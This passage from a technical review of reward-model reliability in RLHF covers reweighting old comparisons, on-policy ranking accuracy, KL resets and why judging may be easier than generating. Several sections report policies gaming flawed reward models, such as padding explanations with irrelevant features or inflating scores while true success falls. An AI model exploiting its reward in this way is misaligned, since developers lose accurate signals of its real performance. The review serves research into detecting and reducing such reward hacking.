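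To see what the trace means, suppose the true reward rises with length at the same rate for all answers, and the reward model only has to learn that rate. The information in a comparison is then roughly proportional to the square of the difference in length. For lengths spread evenly between 50 and 150 words, the squared difference averages about 1,667. For lengths spread evenly between 200 and 500 words, it averages 15,000, about nine times as much. A reward model trained on the short answers would therefore need about nine times as many comparisons to reach the same excess loss on long answers as on short ones. That is much more data, but it would solve the problem. If every old answer had exactly 100 words, however, the comparisons would contain no information about length, and no number of them would be enough.

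Ge and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, no other method can beat ordinary training by more than a constant factor. They think the setting fits modern practice increasingly well, because large models can represent almost any plausible truth. If they are right, the inequality between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\pi$ is correct but matters little for a reward model with billions of weights.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* points out that even models with more weights than training examples can be misspecified. Reward models in particular, however large, can't fit preferences that don't follow a single scale.

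The second reason is that a more flexible reward model needs more from its data. Suppose the reward model in the example could also learn a length at which the effect of extra words reverses. It could then represent the true reward, but answers of 50 to 150 words can't show whether the reversal comes at 200 words, at 300 or never, because all these functions fit the comparisons equally well. The theorem by Ge and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because its basic form assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. The Feeding robot's reward model had the same problem with the spoon.

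Making a reward model larger can therefore replace misspecification with a lack of coverage. The model then learns one of the functions that fit the data equally well, and which one depends on the network's design, its training procedure and the features it acquired in pretraining. Optimists expect those features to lead it to a sensible function, but neither theorem shows whether they do.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

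If the problem is that training optimises for the wrong distribution, the direct remedy is to collect comparisons on the later policy's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama consider this costly and slow, and propose to reuse the old comparisons. They give more weight to pairs that the later policy would be likely to write. The loss on the later policy's answers can be rewritten as an average over the initial policy's:

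$$L_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,\ell(\theta)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss on one comparison, and its weight $w$ is the density ratio, the probability of the pair under the later policy divided by its probability under the initial one. The probability of the prompt and the probability that people choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ both cancel, because neither depends on the policy. Developers can calculate $w$ exactly, since a language model assigns a probability to any answer.

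In the example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the initial policy's pairs had contained two answers of over 200 words, and that nearly all the later policy's pairs do. Those few old pairs would get weights of about 10,000 on average, the others would get weights near zero, and the retrained reward model would learn to penalise length. But if the dataset contains only answers of 50 to 150 words, it has no such pairs to give more weight to. The formula requires the initial policy to give every later answer some chance of appearing. Language models do this in principle, because they never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a finite dataset will still lack most of the unlikely answers.

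Large weights also make the result depend on very few comparisons. If one pair has a weight of 10,000 and 999 other pairs have a weight of 1, the single pair supplies 91% of the total weight, and one careless label could determine what the reward model learns. The paper's error bound reflects this. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $N$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reweighted model $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

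$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta_\pi) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The whole bound therefore goes to zero with enough data, unlike the gap between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\pi$. But both terms are multiplied by $W$. The language-model experiments used 278,496 comparisons, so the last term is $0.005\,WC$ at 95% confidence. The excess loss can never exceed $C$, so the bound is informative only if $W$ is below about 194. When the policy has moved 25 nats from its starting point, the logarithm of the ratio averages 50 for pairs of its answers, and $\exp(50)$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

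Statisticians have long known about this problem. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's own compromise, which raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the full correction, and a power of 0 weights every example equally. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) instead combine models trained with different degrees of correction. They prove that if the model is correctly specified, their method ends up close to the unweighted fit, which agrees with the theorem that ordinary training is enough in that case.

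### What the experiments measured

The main experiments trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama sampled pairs of summaries from the initial policy and labelled them with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained a reward model on these labels and ran PPO until the policy had generated 100,000 answers. They then calculated the weights for the old pairs, retrained the reward model without any new labels, and continued PPO from the current policy. Three rounds use three reward models, with the second and third trained on weighted comparisons.

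At the start of each round, they also reset the value network, which helps PPO by predicting the score an answer will get, and began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one. They chose the current policy because they expected the new reward model to be accurate near it.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. The chatbot results come from a set of short instructions.

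| Task and policy | Initial policy | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

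(The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a related algorithm that does without a value network, in place of PPO.)

Three rounds beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, although the gains on the chatbot task were small. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 points for three rounds. The other rows are single runs. Three rounds also raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and evaluation. Retraining added about 19% to the running time.

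Some of the PPO baselines look weak. The 2.8B policy did worse than the 1B policy with the same algorithm, which suggests poor settings. For Pythia 1B, the team found late in the project that a weaker KL penalty gave PPO a higher gold score, but kept the original value. Tuning the penalty narrowed PPO's gap to the new method but did not close it.

Better policies would support the argument about covariate shift only if they came from more accurate reward models. The paper measures ranking accuracy in a toy problem but not in the language-model experiments. In the toy problem, an "answer" is a point on a plane, the true reward is a surface with many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Its on-policy accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward fell after an initial rise. Retraining with the full weights made the reward model more accurate near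 the current policy, and three rounds produced a nearly optimal policy. This shows that the mechanism is real, but four hidden units can't represent such a surface, so the reward model was certain to be misspecified. Density ratios are also far easier to handle in two dimensions than over a hundred tokens.

### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

The paper's ablations, which apply parts of the method separately, suggest that most of the improvement in language models comes from something else. Each ablation is a single run of Pythia 1B on the summarisation task.

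| Method | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gains. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret because results varied so much between runs in the main experiment. They also might not come from the weights used in retraining the reward model. Retraining may somewhat change the reward model's mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old ones would lose some of its advantage. None of the ablations tests this by retraining the reward model with equal weights.

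The weights were nearly equal. Because raw density ratios vary so much, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised them to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. This turns a ratio of $\exp(50)$ into about 1.05 and a ratio of $\exp(-50)$ into about 0.95. A pair that the later policy is far more likely to write than the initial policy therefore counts only about 10% more than one it is far less likely to write. The main experiments also replaced the initial policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture containing 10% of the later policy's, which caps the ratio at 10 and the final weight at 1.002. The error bound applies to the full weights, so it gives no guarantee for weights flattened this much.

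The team tried stronger corrections in a test with two rounds and a slightly different version of Pythia 1B. Ordinary PPO won 64.4% of comparisons. Raising the ratios to powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. The correction at 0.03 is substantial, since it turns a ratio of $\exp(50)$ into a weight of 4.5, but the policy was no better than at 0.001, where the weights are nearly equal. If the shift in distribution were the main obstacle and reweighting could fix it, a stronger correction should help more, at least until the weights became too uneven. The results show no such trend, though a single run at each of four powers can't rule one out.

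The result for the KL reference counts against the view that a reward model is reliable only near its data. Changing the reference lets the policy move further from the initial policy without a larger penalty. If the original reward model had become useless at that distance, this extra freedom should have made the policy worse.

### Resets without reweighting

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed up on this result by leaving the reward model unchanged and moving the KL reference to the current policy at regular intervals. On the same summarisation task, with the same gold model, these resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, above the 73.6% from three rounds of reweighting. The comparison isn't exact, because the later experiments used GRPO and tuned the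 penalty. The resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B stayed about the same, at 82.0% against 82.5%.

In theory, a weaker penalty should have the same effect as the resets. Each reset lets training multiply an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ once more, so $i$ rounds should ideally give the same result as one round with penalty strength $\beta/i$. In practice, neither a weaker penalty nor one that decreased on this schedule matched the resets. The result therefore depends on how the policy changes during training, as well as on how far the penalty lets it move.

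Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward model's scores. The true reward should change little between two very similar answers, so if the score changes a lot, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that in 10% of the policy's pairs, the answers are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most 0.1, but their scores differ by more than 2. By the paper's bound, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss is then at least 0.025 higher than that of the true reward. Long training between resets tends to steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the score and towards flatter regions. The team got a similar effect by directly penalising the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the average score changes with the policy's weights.

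They also measured the reward model's loss on the current policy's answers, with labels from the gold model. Between resets, this loss fell as the gradient norm fell, although the reward model did not change. With a strong gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the loss dropped below its value at the start of training. So a fixed reward model can have a lower loss on a later policy's answers than on those of the policy that supplied its comparisons. Loss differs from ranking accuracy, and it can fall because the pairs have become easier to tell apart. Still, this result counts against judging a reward model's reliability only by distance from its training data.

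The method misses some errors, and the original argument still applies to them. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the score can also be wrong where it is flat. The length error in the example has no sharp peak for the method to avoid. The learned score rises by 0.02 with each word while the true reward falls by 0.02, so answers of similar length get similar scores, and the error becomes large only over hundreds of words.

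## What happens to ranking accuracy as training proceeds

Researchers who track on-policy accuracy during training have to know which of two answers is really better, so most of their measurements come from artificial tasks or mathematics.

### Four tasks with known rewards

In *D2PO*, Prasann Singhal and colleagues built four tasks whose true reward a program can compute. In Word Collector, the policy writes a 50-word answer and gets one point for each word it includes from a list of 30. In Unique Nouns, its score rises with the number of different nouns it fits into 50 tokens. Contrastive Distillation rewards text to which a language model with 1.3 billion parameters assigns a higher probability than one with 125 million does. In Math, the policy evaluates an arithmetic expression one step at a time and loses points for every edit needed to correct its steps.

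For each task, the team trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs of answers labelled with the true reward, then kept it fixed. The policy generated two answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained the policy on these rankings with DPO. Runs with a static reward model used 64,000 such pairs. The policies were small, with 1.3 billion parameters for Math and 125 million for the other tasks.

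On-policy accuracy fell on most of the tasks, especially Word Collector and Math. At some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Every label came from the true reward, so inconsistent labellers can't be the cause.

The comparisons for Word Collector and Unique Nouns came from UltraFeedback, which consists of other models' answers. This made the test harder for a static reward model, which had to judge unfamiliar text from the start. A reward model trained on the initial policy's own answers might have kept its accuracy for longer.

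The pairs may also have become harder to rank as the policy improved, but another experiment in the paper suggests that this only partly explains the decline. The team started with a reward model trained on 1,600 pairs and updated it during policy training with 1,000 to 4,000 new pairs, sampled from the current policy and labelled with the true reward. The updated model's accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, while the original model often did worse on answers from the same stages of training. Both models ranked the same answers, so the difficulty of the pairs can't explain the difference between them. The updated model was trained on more data in total, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference either, because 50,000 older pairs had not prevented the decline in the first experiment.

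A more realistic experiment repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, ordinary chat prompts, and Eurus, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward. Updating improved accuracy early in training here too, but by less than in the artificial tasks. The near-chance results come from small models on artificial tasks, so they may overstate the problem for larger models. The chat experiment could also understate it, because its gold reward may share some of the smaller model's mistakes.

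### Why inaccurate labels still improved the policy

Although its accuracy fell, the static reward model was still better than no reward model. The team compared it with ordinary offline DPO, which trains the policy directly on the 50,000 labelled pairs. The table gives the final true reward (higher is better).

| Training method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math |
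|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with the static reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the static reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO with the static model's labels did best on all four tasks, including the two where accuracy fell the most. This can happen because the final reward depends on all the labels the policy received, while accuracy late in training describes only the last of them. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 50% while the reward model labels 60,000 pairs. It gets 39,000 right and 21,000 wrong, so correct labels outnumber incorrect ones by 18,000. The first half of training accounts for 13,500 of that difference. If the mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the policy improves a lot at first and then stops improving.

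Offline DPO trains only on correct labels, but those labels all compare old answers. Once the policy's answers have changed, learning which of two old answers is better may do little to improve the new ones. Partly accurate labels on current answers can therefore be more useful than perfect labels on answers the policy would no longer produce.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, but a reward model could also reach 50% accuracy by always preferring the longer answer. Its mistakes would then not cancel out, because training would make the answers longer and longer. A static reward model also doesn't always help. With the same kind of reward model, PPO did worse than offline DPO on Contrastive Distillation and slightly worse on Word Collector. However, the team found PPO less stable in general, so the reward model's rankings may not be the cause.

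Offline DPO is also a weak baseline. A score of 7.8 on Word Collector is far below the maximum of 30, and the team reports higher rewards when it updated the reward model. The size of that improvement on Word Collector is unclear because the paper lists the updated version at about 35, which is above the stated maximum.

### The same answers in another language

An earlier experiment tested a reward model on unfamiliar answers without training a policy. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a public reward model trained on English text. They took a set of human comparisons between summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. A good translation shouldn't change which summary is better, or by how much, so this test mostly separates the effect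 of unfamiliar text from the effect of how hard the pairs are to rank.

The table also gives the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the reward model's predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

| Prompts | Answers | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
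|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. This is a concern for a static reward model, because training changes the policy's answers much more than the prompts. But accuracy on translated answers was still well above chance, and some of the decline may be due to poor translations. Translation also changes answers in very different ways than training a policy to summarise English text better does.

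To vary the size of the shift, the team randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the answers. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original answers. The team notes that the original preferences may no longer apply to summaries that are mostly random words. If the same pattern holds during policy training, a reward model would be most misleading when the answers have changed only a little, because it would make more mistakes without becoming correspondingly less confident.

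LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the overall size of their two scores. This test would flag about 71% of ordinary pairs if it were set to catch 95% of pairs with translated answers. Bradley-Terry training makes detection harder because it leaves the overall size of the scores undetermined.

### Reward models for mathematics

With an answer key, researchers can make the same measurements on larger models and harder tasks. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. They used a process reward model, which gives a reward for each token instead of one score for the whole answer. To test it, they paired correct answers with wrong ones from the policy and counted how often the correct answer got the higher total reward.

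A fixed process reward model started with high accuracy and gradually lost it. Its training data included 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, so the decline wasn't due to a small dataset. Reward models updated on the policy's answers became more accurate during training. Part of this contrast arises because the main updated model started by giving every token a reward of zero, so its accuracy could only improve. But updating the model trained on the 500,000 examples also led to a better policy than keeping it fixed.

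Updating the reward model doesn't always keep it accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in which simple updates drove a similar reward model's accuracy towards chance. The policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updating helped only when the researchers balanced the updates.

The most encouraging result comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model built by their company, FuturixAI. Given a problem and an answer, it returns the probability that the final result is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it and used its probability as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Training lasted 100 steps of 256 answers each. They also checked all 25,600 answers against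 an answer key, which did not affect the reward.

Over the whole run, the judge had an AUROC of 0.956, meaning a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct throughout training. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

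Neither the AUROC nor the gap measures how well the judge ranks two answers to the same prompt. The AUROC mostly compares answers to different problems, so a judge can do well partly by giving higher scores to answers to easy problems. The gap compares averages, and would be the same if a correct answer and a wrong one swapped scores. A stable gap therefore shows that the scores did not become inflated, as they often do under overoptimisation, but it is weak evidence that they still rank answers correctly.

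Agnihotri and Kapoor report one stricter test. When exactly one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Ranking accuracy on these groups was therefore between 59% and 94%, depending on how many wrong answers scored higher when the correct one didn't come first. These figures also cover the whole run, so they don't show how the judge's ranking changed during it, although such a high overall AUROC makes a long collapse in ranking accuracy unlikely.

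The judge did less well in a separate run of 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the initial policy mostly failed. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its probabilities were too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed between 9% and 10% throughout, so the policy did not seem to be learning to fool it. LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar prompts hardly affected calibration, but they measured confidence about pairs of answers, where an error shared by both cancels. When a judge gives a probability for a single answer, an error about how hard the problem is remains.

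### How long the measurements lasted

A run of 100 steps may be too short to reveal a failure. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several verifiers, which are programs or models that decide whether a mathematical answer is correct. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged sampled answers to 1,000 training problems. For one fine-tuned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 iterations, even though the verifier had done well on static tests. The other verifiers stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement.

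*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar failure in a language model trained to carry out multi-step tasks. The score from a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts kept rising, while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all the scores kept rising, so comparing them did not reveal the failure.

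The table lists the studies that checked judgements on the policy's own answers over the course of training.

| Study | Policy size | Task | Length | Result for the fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D2PO* | 125 million to 1.3 billion | Four artificial tasks | 64,000 pairs | Ranking accuracy fell, at times to about 50% |
| Cui and colleagues | 7 billion | Mathematics and code | Main run of 592 steps | Ranking accuracy fell gradually |
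| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | Not compared here | Mathematics | More than 450 iterations | One verifier failed late, others held up |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 1.7 billion | Mathematics | 100 steps | Gap between reward and truth stayed stable |

The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had three advantages: it was about 15 times as large as the policy, it only had to decide whether a final result was correct, and the run was short. None of these experiments changes one of those conditions while keeping the others fixed, so it's hard to know which mattered. The result also comes from a single run with a general-purpose judge, which had not been trained on comparisons of the initial policy's answers. All four studies use a computed reward, an answer key or another language model as the ground truth, so they don't measure how often people would agree with a reward model's ranking of later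 answers.

### Judging unfinished answers

Researchers have made a related claim about value models, which predict how likely the current policy is to finish a partial answer correctly. A value model differs from a reward model because the right prediction depends on which policy will finish the answer. A half-finished proof should get a higher value if a stronger policy will complete it. A value model therefore goes out of date when the policy improves, even if its input stays the same.

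*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional value model, which outputs a number directly, with a generative critic that reasons in words first. The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The team first trained both kinds of model on answers from an initial policy with 8 billion parameters, then continued training them alongside the policy.

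The generative critic picked the better of two possible continuations of an answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the conventional model. With eight continuations, the figures were 33.2% and 20.4%. The generative critic's predictions were also more accurate, especially on unfamiliar problems. Its mean squared error was 20% lower than the conventional model's on problems like those in training, 39% lower on MATH500 and 52% lower on a set of harder competition problems.

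The team concludes that the generative critic stays reliable as the policy evolves, while the conventional one gets worse. This is a reasonable guess, but the test on unfamiliar problems changed only the problems, not the policy, and it used critics from before the joint training. The only evidence from the whole training run is the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 51.9% with the generative critic and 50.4% with the conventional one. Because the critic was updated throughout, this result doesn't show how well a critic that was never updated would have done.

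### Judges with similar accuracy and different mistakes

Reasoning before a judgement doesn't always make a reward model better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing judges that reason before choosing between two stories and others that answer directly. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold labels. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with direct judges reached higher peak quality, as scored by the gold model, in seven of eight matched comparisons.

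Accuracy on a fixed set can be misleading. In one experiment, training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. For much of the run, a policy trained with the improved judge had a higher Elo rating, which is based on wins in pairwise comparisons, than a policy trained with the original judge. Its rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was rated 542.

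A decline in on-policy accuracy would explain this reversal, but Raychev and colleagues did not measure how often the judges agreed with the gold model on the policy's own stories. Another possible explanation for the direct judges' success is that the gold model, which also answers directly and was trained by the same method, may share their mistakes and overrate the policies they trained. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

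Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task with an exact answer. Their 4-billion-parameter policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program works out which features of the request mattered and scores every explanation exactly. The team trained the policy for 150 steps on deliberately imperfect scores while tracking the true scores.

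One imperfect score checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. Before training, it was higher for the worse explanation in 20.8% of test pairs, a ranking accuracy of about 79%. During training, the policy learned to cite nearly every feature. In one case, it listed eight features when three determined the decision. The imperfect score reached 0.940, while the true score on new rules fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

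Another imperfect score rewarded the policy for citing the features that mattered but again did not penalise it for citing irrelevant ones. It misranked 13.2% of the test pairs, and the policy again learned to pad its explanations. A third score, which made random errors about which features the policy had cited, misranked slightly more pairs (14.3%) but did not lead to padding. Its errors weakened the training signal without consistently rewarding any particular bad behaviour. Two scores with nearly the same ranking accuracy can therefore have very different effects on a policy.

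These scores are fixed rules, so they have no training data for the policy to move away from. They rated padded explanations too highly from the beginning, and the policy learned to write more of them. A learned reward model can fail in the same way, even on answers like those in its training data, if policy training makes the answers it overrates more common.

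## Whether judging an answer is easier to learn than producing one

In many of the experiments so far, a static reward model improved the policy even though its labels contained no human judgement beyond the original comparisons. The usual explanation is the *generation-verification gap*, the amount by which judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. But "easier" can mean that judging takes less computation, that it takes less data to learn, or that a learned judge extrapolates further.

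Millidge took the claim about computation from complexity theory. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through 50 points takes about 50 steps, but there are up to $3 \times 10^{62}$ possible routes, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every network.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the claim about data with a maze. A reward model only needs comparisons showing that routes to the goal are better than routes that don't reach it. A policy has to learn the best direction in every cell, so it needs comparisons that cover the whole maze.

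A static reward model can keep ranking answers correctly only if the claim about extrapolation is true, because it has to rank answers unlike those in its training data. That claim doesn't follow from the other two. For example, the made-up reward model that counted errors and words was simple and exactly right about short answers, but it misranked some long ones.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

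There are two ways to train a policy on a set of comparisons. Offline training, such as DPO on the original pairs, adjusts the policy directly. Online training first fits a reward model to the pairs, then uses it to judge new answers from the policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model can at best preserve the information in the comparisons.

They prove that under idealised assumptions, the two methods give exactly the same policy. The proof starts from the fact that any policy is also a reward model, if one takes the logarithm of an answer's probability as its score:

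$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

With this score, the Bradley-Terry formula simplifies to

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

A policy that gives one answer a probability of 30% and another 10% predicts that 75% of people prefer the first. Offline training chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ whose predictions best fit the comparisons.

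Online training finds the best-fitting reward model $\hat r$, then looks for the policy that maximises the average score plus entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. Entropy replaces the KL penalty here to keep the proof simple. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(x,y))$. If the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy, the best fit is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, and taking the exponential gives back $\hat\pi$. This holds for any number of comparisons and any distribution of answers. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with a KL penalty, if the policy can also represent the ideal solutions.

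The proof assumes that the reward model and policy can represent the same functions, and that training finds the exact optimum at each stage. The first assumption is roughly realistic, because developers usually build both from the same language model.

### The gain in practice

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. They started the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model and trained both on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. For online training, they followed Dong and colleagues in applying the DPO loss to the answers that the reward model ranked best and worst, in this case out of 25 summaries of each post. All the policies had the same loss function and settings, and only the data differed.

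The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three training runs. The figures come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the initial policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
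| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training came out about 6 points ahead at both sizes when it started from the same policy and took the same number of steps. Each evaluation used 600 posts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences in the table mean little. But the overall pattern contradicts the theorem's prediction, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in a way that affects the result.

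One possible reason is that labels on a policy's current answers are more relevant than labels on old ones, as the results of *D2PO* suggested. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the labels help, because a reward model's labels contain nothing that wasn't already in the comparisons or the language model. They are right that the labels add no information, but a training method may not extract all the information in its data, so labels on current answers could still help by putting some of it in a more usable form.

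The team tested a version of this idea by using the reward model to label answers to many more prompts. If such labels made the training problem easier to solve, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate by only 0.5 points for the smaller policy and 0.4 for the larger.

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, since the human comparisons included summaries from many different models. To test this, the team made a narrower dataset from the initial policy's answers alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset reached 56.8%, and a further round of online training raised that to 65.2%. The static reward model had been trained only on comparisons of the initial policy's answers, but its rankings still helped a policy that DPO had already improved. However, the test covers only one further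 round, and GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation.

### Fewer comparisons for a simpler function

Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that a good reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it, so fewer comparisons are enough to find it. The standard argument for this counts the candidates that a learner has to choose between. Suppose one of $M$ candidates ranks every pair correctly, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the comparisons it has seen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen candidate misranks less than a share $\epsilon$ of new pairs from the same distribution once the number of comparisons reaches

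$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

In a made-up example with 1,000 simple reward functions and a billion policies, a learner needs about 200 comparisons to choose a reward function and about 475 to choose a policy, for an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence. Online training would need only about 200, because each reward function determines its own best policy, and finding that policy takes computation but no further comparisons.

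This count shows no advantage in real networks, because a reward model built from the same language model as the policy has as many candidates to choose from. The explanation therefore also assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this tendency, and Swamy and colleagues don't rely on any particular one. If this assumption holds, reward modelling finds a simple function first, and reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for it. Swamy and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to offline training restricted to policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, provided that the policy model can represent them exactly. They know of no other practical way to impose this restriction.

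It may seem odd that a policy is harder to learn than a reward function when each determines the other. The difference is that a reward model scores finished answers, whereas a policy has to choose the first token before any of the rest exists. The value it needs for a token $a$ that follows the partial answer $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

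Suppose two answers that begin with one word have rewards of 2 and −2, and two that begin with another word both have a reward of 1. The value of each opening word is the log of the sum of the exponentials of its answers' rewards, which is 2.02 for the first word and 1.69 for the second, so the best policy chooses the first word 58% of the time. A reward model only has to score the four answers correctly, but the policy's choice of opening word depends on these sums. For summaries of 53 tokens, the limit in these experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sums cover about $10^{249}$ possible answers. Offline training has to learn these sums from examples, so the difference in computation can become a difference in the amount of data needed.

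If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy completely. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the advantage stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points, which is larger than in the later version's main results. They conclude that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. This may be true, but their experiment shows no sign of the predicted decline.

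### Two tasks where the gain disappears

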